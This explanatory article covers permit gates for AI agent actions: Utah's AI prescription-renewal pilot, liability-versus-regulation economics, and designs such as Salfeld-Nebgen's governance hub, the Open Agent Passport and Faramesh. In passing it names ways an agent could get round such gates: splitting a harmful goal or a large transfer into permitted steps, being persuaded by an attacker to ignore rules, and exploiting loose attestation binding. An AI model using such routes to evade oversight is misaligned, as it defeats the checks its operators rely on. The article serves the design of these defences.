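# Permits for AI actions: how authorisation gates could work and who would run them

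## What a permit for an AI action is

A permit is an authorisation, limited in scope and time, without which an act may not go ahead. Building permits and pilots' licences are examples. A permit system for artificial intelligence (AI) would require such an authorisation for an AI developer, an AI system or a single action by an AI system. A gate is the point at which the act is on hold until someone shows a permit or an issuer refuses one.

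Permits for single actions have become a practical subject because AI systems now take actions as well as produce text. A chatbot writes a reply and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, with little human direction. It affects the outside world through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function, such as sending money or deleting a file. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for checking these requests, treats each one as a name, a set of parameters and a context. An agent refunding an order might call a function named "issue refund", with the amount and card number as parameters and the customer's complaint as context. *Right-to-Act* (2026) lists fund transfers, account restrictions, database operations and infrastructure changes among the actions that model outputs can now trigger.

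An agent's tool call is a convenient place for a gate because the action has not happened yet. Software between the agent and the tool can compare the request with a policy (written, software-readable rules for which requests to allow) and let it through, refuse it or pass it to a person. Most of what an agent does, such as reading documents or drafting text, would not need this check. An action that needs a permit under the rules is a governed action, and a permit for one specific act by an agent is an action permit.

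*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) compares permits for AI actions with the way institutions already treat physicians, judges and financial officers. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but in the paper's example a prescription for a controlled substance needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), each confirmed by a separate authority. For an AI agent, these confirmations would be attestations, which are signed statements by independent sources that some fact holds. The agent could plan freely but could not carry out a governed action by itself. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could still obtain a valid permit for a bad purpose, or split a harmful goal into steps that each look legitimate, much as a physician can write a procedurally correct prescription for an illegitimate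 reason.

### How a permit differs from registration, disclosure, audit and liability

In the US state of Utah, for example, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service run by the company Doctronic since January 2026. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026), so the company needed permission. It obtained a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which the parties signed in October 2025, although the Utah Office of AI Policy's text of it is titled *Draft Agreement* (2026). Legally, the agreement is a waiver in which the state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action against otherwise unlawful conduct as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described the step to ABC News as "giving something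 that is not human a medical license". In effect, the agreement is an operating licence, meaning a permit for an AI system to do a kind of work over a period.

The same agreement contains several duties that are easy to confuse with a permit. Doctronic must register to do business in Utah. Registration identifies the operator to the state, but any firm can register, and doing so doesn't give it the right to renew prescriptions. Before the AI proceeds with a request, Doctronic must also tell each user that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data, and where to complain. A disclosure duty alone leaves a company free to act once it has made the disclosure. Doctronic must also send the state monthly reports with counts of accepted and denied requests and the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI. Officials can use these reports to audit the work only after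 it is done.

Liability rules determine who pays for harm, and a permit need not change them. The agreement leaves injured patients' legal remedies intact, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm from its products. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises work in which the health-law scholar Michelle Mello raises this problem. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah officials published draft legislation on 24 November 2026 that would bar such agreements from waiving malpractice liability.

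A gate can turn into an audit while the same people keep doing much the same work. Under the Utah agreement, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, which makes the review a gate. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards, and from then on the company reviews 5–10% of renewals each month. A doctor may read the same file just as carefully in the second phase, but by then the patient may already have the tablets. The November draft makes the same distinction. Its definition of "meaningful review", as Nonalgorithmic reports, excludes checks on a sample, checks after the output has reached the patient, and any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it. It also excludes review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge the one at hand.

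### Five places where a gate can stand

A gate can apply when a model is trained, when it is released, when a system is licensed for a kind of work, when a class of actions is authorised, or when a single action is taken. The refill service can illustrate all five. Suppose it runs on a general-purpose model that another company built.

The earliest gate, a training permit, comes before that model exists. It would allow the developer to build a model above some threshold, such as a set amount of computing power. The issuer would ask how large the training run will be, how the developer will protect the finished model from theft, and which test results would make the developer stop training. It would not ask about prescriptions, because nobody would yet know that a company in Utah will use the model for them.

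A release permit would allow the developer to make the finished model available to users. Because the model is finished, the issuer could test whether it invents drug interactions, or whether a user can talk it out of its safety rules. Requiring a regulator to accept test evidence before a product goes on sale is known as approval regulation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already plays this role in American medicine. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts told ABC News that Doctronic's service now does. The company's executives regard the service as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A single product can therefore need permits from two different issuers, and its maker can dispute whether one of them is required.

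Utah placed its gate at the third point, the operating licence, where the state judges whether a particular company, with its particular system and supervising doctors, is fit to renew prescriptions for a year. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now requires applicants to supply a product demonstration that officials can probe for weaknesses, the test cases from the company's own attempts to break a generative system, and documents including an insurance policy. Outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience also examine the proposal.

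Permission for a class of actions is narrower than a licence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) illustrates it with a trading agent that has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000 each. For the refill service, the class is 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs on a fixed list, excluding controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment. The issuer must decide which medicines are safe enough to renew this way, and how many times before the patient must see a clinician. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the list has 191 drugs and that the company left out all injectable ones as a precaution. Advance review can also end sooner for some classes than for others. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes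 the threshold for advance review as 250 requests in each group of medicines, whereas the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall. If the threshold applies to each group, blood-pressure tablets could be renewed automatically while a doctor still approves every antidepressant renewal.

The last gate determines whether a single action is allowed, in this case whether a particular patient may have a particular drug at a particular dose that day. Doctronic's system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the bottle or label, checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the database shows a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Doctronic runs these checks on its own system. In Salfeld-Nebgen's version, separate authorities would sign the results, and the software deciding on the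 prescription would refuse it if any signature were missing.

Permission for a class of actions cannot replace this last check when the facts change from case to case. The trading agent with the $10,000 limit may still need compliance clearance for a particular $8,000 order. Approvals also go out of date. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that evidence can expire between approval and execution, a new version of the policy can replace the old one, and an approval may cover an earlier version of the action. A doctor's approval of a 10-milligram dose on Monday does not permit 20 milligrams on Wednesday, and it may not even be valid for 10 if the patient started taking an interacting drug on Tuesday.

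Moving the gate from training to individual actions provides this detail, but it requires a decision for every action instead of one decision covering everything that people later do with the model. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the work of collecting several attestations for each action makes the method a poor fit for routine, high-volume work.

### The parts of a permit

A complete permit has the same parts at any of the five places. The table sets them beside Utah's agreement with Doctronic.

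| Part | What it settles | In the Utah agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Who asks, and who must keep to the terms | Doctronic |
| Issuer | Who can grant or refuse | The Office of AI Policy, jointly with the Division of Professional Licensing |
| Evidence | What the applicant must show | A written proposal with a safety protocol |
| Decision rule | What counts as good enough | Officials' judgement; several measures, with no pass marks |
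| Scope and expiry | Which acts, and for how long | Renewals of listed drugs for Utah residents; 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more |
| Enforcement point | Who or what stops an act without a permit | At first a physician; later the company's software, with pharmacists able to refer a case to a doctor |
| Record | What others can check afterwards | A log of each decision point, and monthly reports |
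| Revocation | How the permission ends early | Either the Office or the company may end it at any time, for any reason |
| Appeal | Where a party can contest a decision | No special procedure; Utah courts hear disputes |

Whose objections count depends on who issues the permit. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of AI Policy cannot grant an agreement unless the agency that regulates the industry joins it. The state's medical licensing board has only an advisory role. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked for the immediate suspension of the pilot. State officials refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

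Doctronic's proposal offered little evidence about the AI's ability to renew prescriptions. It relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription. Officials can tighten an evidence condition later. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example includes that record among its required attestations.

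The decision rule is even looser, because the agreement lists the measures that count, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set the level required to begin the next phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Officials must judge whether 91% is enough. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review.

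The rule for permitting a single action can be exact. The design in *Before the Tool Call* always returns the same decision for the same inputs, and it refuses the request if the agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* defines four outcomes: Permit, Deny, Hold (a required condition is unresolved) and Escalate (someone else with authority must decide). Only Permit lets the action proceed.

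An expiry date forces the issuer to review the permit. The first 12 months of the Utah agreement ended in October 2026. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running under an agreement, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

### The position in December 2026

Gates on single actions exist mainly as software that companies run on their own agents, under rules they write themselves. According to Salfeld-Nebgen, the usual tools intercept tool calls and check details such as the tool's name and parameters, but do not consult the outside authorities that know whether a licence is valid. Salfeld-Nebgen's alternative is a proof of concept.

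Permits from a public body are rare. Utah approved three more health pilots in the autumn (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services formally. Use is low even where a permit is in force. From January to September 2026, Doctronic's pilot received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites.

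## When permission in advance beats punishment afterwards

A society can control a risky activity by requiring permission beforehand or by holding people liable afterwards for the harm they cause. Most everyday conduct is subject only to liability. Nobody needs a permit to carry a ladder through a shop, but anyone who breaks a window with it must pay for the glass.

In theory, liability can make permits unnecessary. *Liability for Accidents* (2008), an encyclopedia entry by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains why. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that costs h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. A firm that has to pay for every accident faces the same expected cost, so it chooses the precautions that minimise it, and no official has to check anything.

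Permits become attractive when this mechanism fails. Shavell's 1983 working paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether that party would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

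### Shavell's four conditions applied to AI agents

Liability works better than permits when the people running an activity understand its risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. A company with a refund agent knows its customers, and no regulator could judge a $40 refund better. For other actions, someone else has the decisive facts. The DEA, for example, knows whether a prescriber's registration is valid, while the company running the agent may not. Developers of the most capable models are still finding out what can go wrong. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tort liability (the duty to compensate for wrongful harm) can have perverse effects in their case, because society relies on these developers to discover the risks.

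A developer can also be more optimistic than everyone else despite having the same information. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a mathematical model to show why this weakens liability. If society puts the chance of a $1 million harm at 1 in 10,000, the expected bill is $100. A developer who puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects a bill of $10 and will reject a $50 safeguard that society would want. Charging in advance could correct for this, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would gain by pretending to be pessimistic. In the model, the best policy is a limited trial followed by approval or withdrawal, and the regulator steps in only when uncertainty is high. This result assumes that society's beliefs are the right ones, so if the developer's optimism is justified, the policy holds back a safe product.

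Liability also deters less when the company responsible can't pay for the harm. An AI agent owns nothing, so any claim falls on the company that runs it or on the model's developer. Shavell notes that firms often cause harm well beyond their assets. A start-up with $2 million loses the same amount whether its error costs other people $2 million or $200 million, because either would bankrupt it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that in practice liability works largely through insurers. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, companies typically buy partial cover and take too little care. A permit can require the precaution itself, whatever the company's assets.

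A lawsuit can happen only if someone notices the harm, traces it to an agent and finds the operator. Because injurers sometimes escape liability, Shavell proposes higher damages, so that if victims succeed in one case out of four, courts award four times the harm. But raising the award adds nothing if the company cannot pay for even the original harm. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, examines registration and identification of autonomous agents, which would at least make operators easier to find. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes letting courts treat missing or self-serving logs as evidence of defective design and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled them. Neither measure helps a victim whom the law bars from suing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal to require certification before deployment in government and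 other high-risk uses, partly because legal immunities limit redress there.

Administrative cost is the condition that most favours liability for AI agents. Courts incur costs only after harm, whereas a gate incurs them on every governed action. Shavell cites estimates that it takes a dollar or more in legal and other costs to get one dollar to a victim. But if one action in 10,000 does $1,000 of harm, compensating the victim through the courts would cost about $1,000 on top of the compensation, while reviewing all 10,000 actions at $2 each would cost $20,000.

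Negligence, the usual liability rule, also gives a careful firm no reason to limit how often it does something risky, because a firm pays for accidents only if it took too little care. This matters for software because an operator who meets the legal standard could run a million agents instead of a thousand and leave other people to bear a thousand times the harm that still occurs despite that care.

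Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. AI agents' tool calls can involve either kind of risk, since the same agent may be able to issue a refund and delete a hospital's records. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together, because regulators lack perfect information and some injurers avoid being sued or cannot pay. *Acting with AI* combines them by making confirmation gates part of the care that the law expects of developers, so a company that leaves one out could lose its case. Scholars disagree about how to balance the two for the most capable models. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that tort law should mostly fill gaps until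 regulation arrives.

### A rule for when a gate is worth its cost

Simple arithmetic can show whether a gate is worthwhile for a class of actions. Let p be the chance that an action causes harm, H the size of that harm, and c the share of harmful actions the gate catches. The gate then prevents p·c·H of harm per action on average.

Every request also has a review cost, r, and a delay cost, d. The gate will wrongly refuse a share f of the good actions, each worth b. Good actions make up 1 − p of the total, so wrongful refusals cost (1 − p)·f·b per action. An issuer should require a permit when

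p·c·H > r + d + (1 − p)·f·b

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the gate stops 80% of those. Each action costs $2 to review and $3 in delay. The gate also wrongly refuses 1% of good actions, which are worth $500 each.

| Per action | Harm of $1 million | Harm of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $80.00 | $0.08 |
| Review and delay | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Good actions wrongly refused | $5.00 | $5.00 |
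| Net effect of the gate | gain of $70.00 | loss of $9.92 |

The gate costs $10 and prevents $80 of harm when $1 million is at stake, but only eight cents of harm when $1,000 is at stake. The cost equals the harm prevented at about $125,000, so a company facing these figures could hold only actions that might do more damage than that and let the rest through. It would have to apply the limit to running totals, or an agent could stay under it by splitting one large transfer into many small ones.

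The high-stakes result holds even if the estimates are far off. The gate would break even while catching only a tenth of the harmful actions, or while wrongly refusing 15% of the good ones. The low-stakes result is equally robust. Even if review were free and instant, wrongful refusals would cost $5 per action, about sixty times the harm prevented. The rate of wrongful refusals would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6,250 for the gate to break even.

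Automation lowers r and d. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which a responsible person writes judgments in advance as clauses, software applies them to each act, and only certain kinds of act go back to that person for a decision. One person can then govern far more acts. These clauses reduce harmful acts but do not eliminate them, and Noam Kolt, a legal scholar the paper cites, warns that agents will meet situations their designers never contemplated. Writing the judgment in advance may therefore lower c as well as r and d.

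Shavell's conditions affect the rule through p, which should be the chance of harm that remains when the company already knows it could be sued. A wealthy company that expects to lose in court may have a low p even without a gate, but a company with no assets may not. The rule also leaves out the cost of setting up the system, and using it requires putting a price on every harm, including a patient's death.

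### Approval regulation and frontier AI

A bank can estimate p and H from millions of past payments, but nobody has such a record for a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). A release permit would also have to cover everything people might do with the model.

Approval regulation requires the applicant to produce the missing knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the two parts of this approach, mandatory tests and the regulator's veto over the next step, reinforce each other. A firm tests more, and follows the regulator's methods more closely, because it cannot sell the product without approval. A firm with further products in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. Most of the expense comes from the experiments, and little from the decision.

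Medicines suit permission in advance because a drug is a particular molecule from a known company. Toxicologists know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate from large trials how often they occur.

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but developers and their customers can train a frontier AI model further or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks. Regulators would have to decide how large a change requires a new approval. They would also struggle to pool evidence, because incident reports about an AI system may concern versions that behave differently, whereas reports from thousands of patients concern the same pill. Finally, a gate at release may come too late, because thieves can copy and use a model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug harms nobody if it is never sold.

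The second difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with frontier AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Testers who attack a model to find its flaws mostly try what somebody has already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis similarly failed to include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from such limits that remedies after harm need more attention. That is reasonable for harms a court can put right, but such remedies don't help with harms too large for anyone to compensate.

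AI risks can also spread to people who never used the product, and across borders. A country that refuses approval may still suffer from a model that another country allowed, and strict rules may push laboratories to places with lax ones. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. Regulators have one advantage, because the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators can notice them. That advantage would shrink if training needed less computing power.

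Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this proves approval regulation impossible for AI. A gate on single actions avoids part of the first difficulty, because a tool call has a name and parameters no matter which version of a model produced it. The issuer still has to judge how likely the call is to cause harm.

### A gate that uses a cautious estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gate for cases in which nobody knows the true probability that a proposed action will do harm. The gate calculates a cautious upper bound on that probability and blocks the action if the bound is above a set limit.

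The software holds many theories of how the world works and gives each a weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so a theory's new weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what the software observed. Each theory also predicts the chance that the proposed action will do harm. Averaging these predictions can hide a serious warning. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict a 0%, 1% and 20% chance of harm. The weighted average is 2.3%. With a limit of 5%, the action would go ahead, although the true chance of harm is 20% if the third theory is right.

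The cautious gate uses the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible as its bound. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is 0.05, the gate keeps the third theory, since its 10% is more than 5% of the total. The bound is then 20%, and the gate blocks the action. If α is 0.2, the gate excludes the third theory, the bound falls to 1%, and the action goes ahead.

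Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method, given a tolerated chance of failure, δ. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays among the plausible ones at every step, and the bound is never below the true chance of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a starting weight above zero, but nobody would know that weight in practice. If it were 1%, a guarantee with 95% confidence would need an α below 0.0005, which would keep many alarming theories among the plausible ones. A simpler version of the gate doesn't need α, but its guarantee begins only after some unknown amount of data. It also assumes independent observations from an unchanging source, which is rarely the case because an agent's own choices affect what it observes.

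Bengio and colleagues tested the gates in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The rewards were partly unpredictable, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a gate with a very low α blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom exploded but earned little. A high α blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the gate performed much like one that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a gate given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance of harm per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

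So the proof gives safety, but it is unknown how many good actions would be refused, and the researchers put this first on their list of open problems. They also need a way to compute the weights for realistic theories, a usable definition of harm, and protection against an agent that learns to exploit errors in the estimate. The limit on acceptable risk can be based on the stakes. If a good action is worth $500 and a harmful one does $1 million of damage, refusing is better once the chance of harm passes about 1 in 2,000. A bound that greatly exaggerates the risk would lead to many harmless actions being refused.

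### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free by default to try out new technologies. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that companies learn to make products better and safer through trial and error, and that permits interrupt this learning. The resulting loss is hard to see because nobody can count the products that never appeared. Rules written in advance also miss harms that nobody foresaw. He therefore prefers remedies such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

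R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), which Thierer wrote with Neil Chilson, applies the argument to licences. It argues that companies update AI systems so often, weekly or even daily, that an assessment could be obsolete before anyone finished it. It also argues that established companies would help shape the rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, by the same writers, adds that officials delay too much because they are blamed for approving a harmful product, but seldom for the suffering caused by holding up a good one. A commentary from AEI, another Washington think tank, expresses doubt that a government could certify a model as safe when its own developers cannot eliminate its errors. Some supporters of stronger regulation share part of this concern. The AI Now Institute sees value in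 making companies vet their systems before release, but warns of "check-box certification" and of regulators who come to serve the industry.

Much of this fits inside the decision rule. The unseen losses are the delay, d, and the lost value of good actions, f·b, and Thierer and Chilson give a good reason to expect officials to underestimate both. Their argument is strongest against release permits, because a delayed release holds up every use of a model, including the harmless ones. With action permits, a company can release a model and update it daily, and only the bank transfer or the deletion has to wait. Permission can even encourage activity. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) build on Shavell's work with an account in which firms learn in advance, through regulation, where they stand with the authorities.

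Thierer also makes an exception in the 2022 essay, accepting strict precaution for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or that directly threaten life. The "or" suggests that one of these features is enough. In R Street's *Weekend Interview* (2025), a similar list ends with "irreversible, and catastrophic", so a harm would apparently have to meet every test. If an agent deleted a company's only backup, the harm would be immediate and irreversible but not catastrophic for society, so it would qualify under the first wording but not the second.

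The high-probability test conflicts most directly with the decision rule. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is not high, but in the worked example it justifies a gate when $1 million is at stake. Trial and error is a good way to learn if people can recover and try again, but it is much less useful if the first error ruins them.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome when the probability of catastrophe is unknown. Without limits, that principle could justify a gate on almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* makes the related criticism that precaution gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Tokson's principle is easier to defend if it applies only to a short list of actions with a known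 route to severe and permanent damage.

Officials' fear of blame remains a problem even at such a narrow gate. But a refused request leaves a record, unlike a product that nobody developed. An issuer can review a sample of refusals, count how many of the requested actions would have been harmless, and use that count to estimate f.

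## How a permit for a single action works

An action permit works only if the agent cannot act without one. AI agents usually hold the passwords or access keys for their tools and call the tools directly. A rule against a certain action is then only an instruction, which the agent may misread or an attacker may persuade it to ignore. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent does not hold the keys for governed actions. Only separate software, called the governance hub, can carry out those actions, and the agent collects evidence and delivers it to the hub.

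### From declaration to execution

The agent first declares its intent by telling the hub which governed action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the required attestations. The list comes from a published file on that type of action, which also gives the address of each attestation's source. The agent reads the file at the time of the request, so an organisation can add a requirement without changing the agent.

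The agent then contacts each source. Every source checks one condition, such as whether a licence is valid, and returns a message with its own name, the request's identifier, an expiry time and the answer. It adds a digital signature, computed from the whole message with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification would fail if the agent had changed a "no" to a "yes" or pasted in the identifier of a different request.

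Some conditions depend on a calculation rather than a record that a source can look up. For example, the agent can calculate a dose by running approved code itself, then send the hub a proof that it ran exactly that code. The proof can come from secure hardware or a cryptographic method.

Once the agent submits its evidence, the hub makes four checks before it applies the policy. If a request fails any of them, the hub stops processing it.

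| Check | What the hub confirms | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The message fits the public key on file for that source | The agent altered an answer |
| Binding | The message carries the identifier of this request | The agent reused a drug check from another prescription |
| Freshness | The message has not expired | The agent submitted at 12:06 a message that expired at 12:05 |
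| Completeness | Every required attestation is present | The agent never contacted the licensing authority |

The hub then combines the verified answers and refuses the action unless they meet every condition in the policy. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, an agent may deploy new code only if it has passed its tests, the tests cover at least 80% of it, two reviewers have approved it, no review comments remain open, and a scan has found no serious security flaws.

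If the policy allows the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a signed token valid only for that action. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a separate design, the token names the agent, the action, the resource, the session and the declared intent. It also sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls, and lists any steps that must come first and any actions that the agent may not combine. A tool's operator can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. But the signature doesn't show whether the token has since been revoked or how many calls remain, so a gateway in front of the tool looks up both before each call.

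Finally, the hub writes the decision to a log. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the earlier ones, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later ones. An outsider can check the original signatures, apply the policy again and confirm that the same facts lead to the same decision. A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require as evidence.

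### A prescription and a refusal

Suppose a clinical agent concludes that a patient needs a controlled substance. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, it declares the action "prescribe medication", and the hub asks for attestations from the health-record, drug-interaction and DEA licence services. The policy permits the prescription only under these conditions:

- The drug-interaction check found no problem.
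- The DEA licence is valid.
- The patient is at least 18.
- If the drug is a controlled substance, the licence covers its schedule (the legal category that reflects its potential for abuse).
- If the patient has transferred from another provider, a receipt shows that an earlier governed action released the medical records.

Suppose the patient is 54 and has not transferred, and the agent proposes oxycodone, a Schedule II painkiller. The interaction service finds no problem and reports that the drug is a controlled substance. The licence service reports that the prescriber's licence is valid but covers only Schedules III to V. All three messages are genuine, current and bound to this request, so the request passes the hub's four checks. But it fails the policy's fourth condition, so the hub refuses the prescription and logs the evidence.

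The agent cannot get a different answer by rewording the request. It could involve a prescriber whose licence covers Schedule II or propose a different drug, such as tramadol, which is in Schedule IV. The new drug would need a new declaration and interaction check, because the old attestation is tied to the old identifier.

The example also shows that the details of the binding matter. In Salfeld-Nebgen's sample message from the interaction service, the signed answers do not include the name of the drug or the patient, and only the identifier links them to the prescription. If the service relied on the agent for the drug's name, a faulty agent could declare oxycodone to the hub and ask the service about ibuprofen, and every signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the service would have to get the details from the hub or include them in the message it signs.

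### The Open Agent Passport

Many tool calls don't justify consulting outside authorities. With the Open Agent Passport, which Uchi Uchibeke of APort Technologies presents in *Before the Tool Call*, whether a call is allowed depends on information already available when the agent makes it. The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Uchibeke's sample passport lets a research agent fetch web pages, read files and charge payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day.

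Uchibeke writes the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, P is the passport and Π is a policy pack, meaning a set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. D is the decision, which is ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE, and L is a signed log entry. The function must have five properties:

- **Determinism:** the same inputs always give the same decision.
- **Completeness:** every valid set of inputs gets a decision.
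- **Fail-closed:** an invalid passport or an unavailable policy leads to DENY.
- **Non-bypassability:** the tool call cannot run unless the decision is ALLOW.
- **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed log entry.

A deterministic gate helps security because no AI model takes part in the decision. An attacker may persuade the agent that a transfer is urgent and legitimate, but the gate only compares the amount and recipient with the limits.

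The software checks the conditions in a fixed order. It confirms that the passport is active and lists the type of action. It then finds the matching policy pack and checks that the issuer has verified the agent's identity thoroughly enough for that pack. Verification ranges from none, through an email address or an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, to government identity documents and bank statements. Next, the software tests the call against each rule in the pack. Each rule describes a reason for refusal, so a single match returns DENY, with a code that lets the agent explain the refusal to its user. If no rule matches, the software returns ESCALATE if the passport requires human approval and ALLOW if it doesn't. Uchibeke's software does not yet implement ESCALATE, so companies that want a person to decide must build that step themselves.

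Because of this order, the software refuses an action that no policy pack covers, but allows one that a pack covers if none of the pack's rules matches the call. The sample pack for refunds has three rules, which refuse amounts over the limit, unsupported currencies and unlisted reason codes. A $400 refund with an accepted reason code would pass even if the customer had never bought anything, because no rule checks for a purchase. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub refuses by default, but it also cannot enforce a condition that the policy's author forgot to write.

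### Faramesh

A rule can also fail because an agent describes the action in unexpected words. If the policy restricts changes to "production", the live version of a service, it might not catch a request that says "prod". *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) addresses this by converting every request into a standard form before any rule applies. The form records who is acting, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how far the effects could spread, and the context, but not the agent's reasons. "Deploy the payments service to production" and a structured call to "release" the same service produce the same form, and therefore the same fingerprint.

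Faramesh then returns PERMIT, DEFER or DENY, based on the standard form, the policy and the current state of the system. The state can include running totals, such as the amount spent so far that day. DEFER puts the action on hold, often for a person to review. If the person approves it, the approval becomes part of the state and Faramesh evaluates the request again. Faramesh can still refuse an approved request if other transfers have used up the day's budget while it was waiting.

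In Faramesh, the equivalent of a permit is a signed artifact, and a tool accepts a request only if its artifact matches the action's fingerprint. The artifact also identifies the policy version and the state behind the decision, and the tool rejects it if either has changed. Each fingerprint can normally be used for only one execution, which prevents accidental duplicates. But two genuine $50 refunds to the same customer would look like one action unless the standard form included a distinguishing detail, such as an order number.

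| | Salfeld-Nebgen's hub | Open Agent Passport | Faramesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | Signed answers from outside sources | The call's contents and the passport's limits | The standard form of the action and the current state |
| Possible decisions | Permit or refuse | Allow, deny or escalate | Permit, defer or deny |
| What stops an action without a permit | The agent has no keys | The agent's software waits for the decision | The tool demands a signed artifact |
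| Running totals | Only if a source attests to them | None in version 1.0 | Part of the state |

The designs can be used together. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests using checks on tool calls for most of an agent's work and attestations for the few high-stakes actions.

### What a valid permit cannot guarantee

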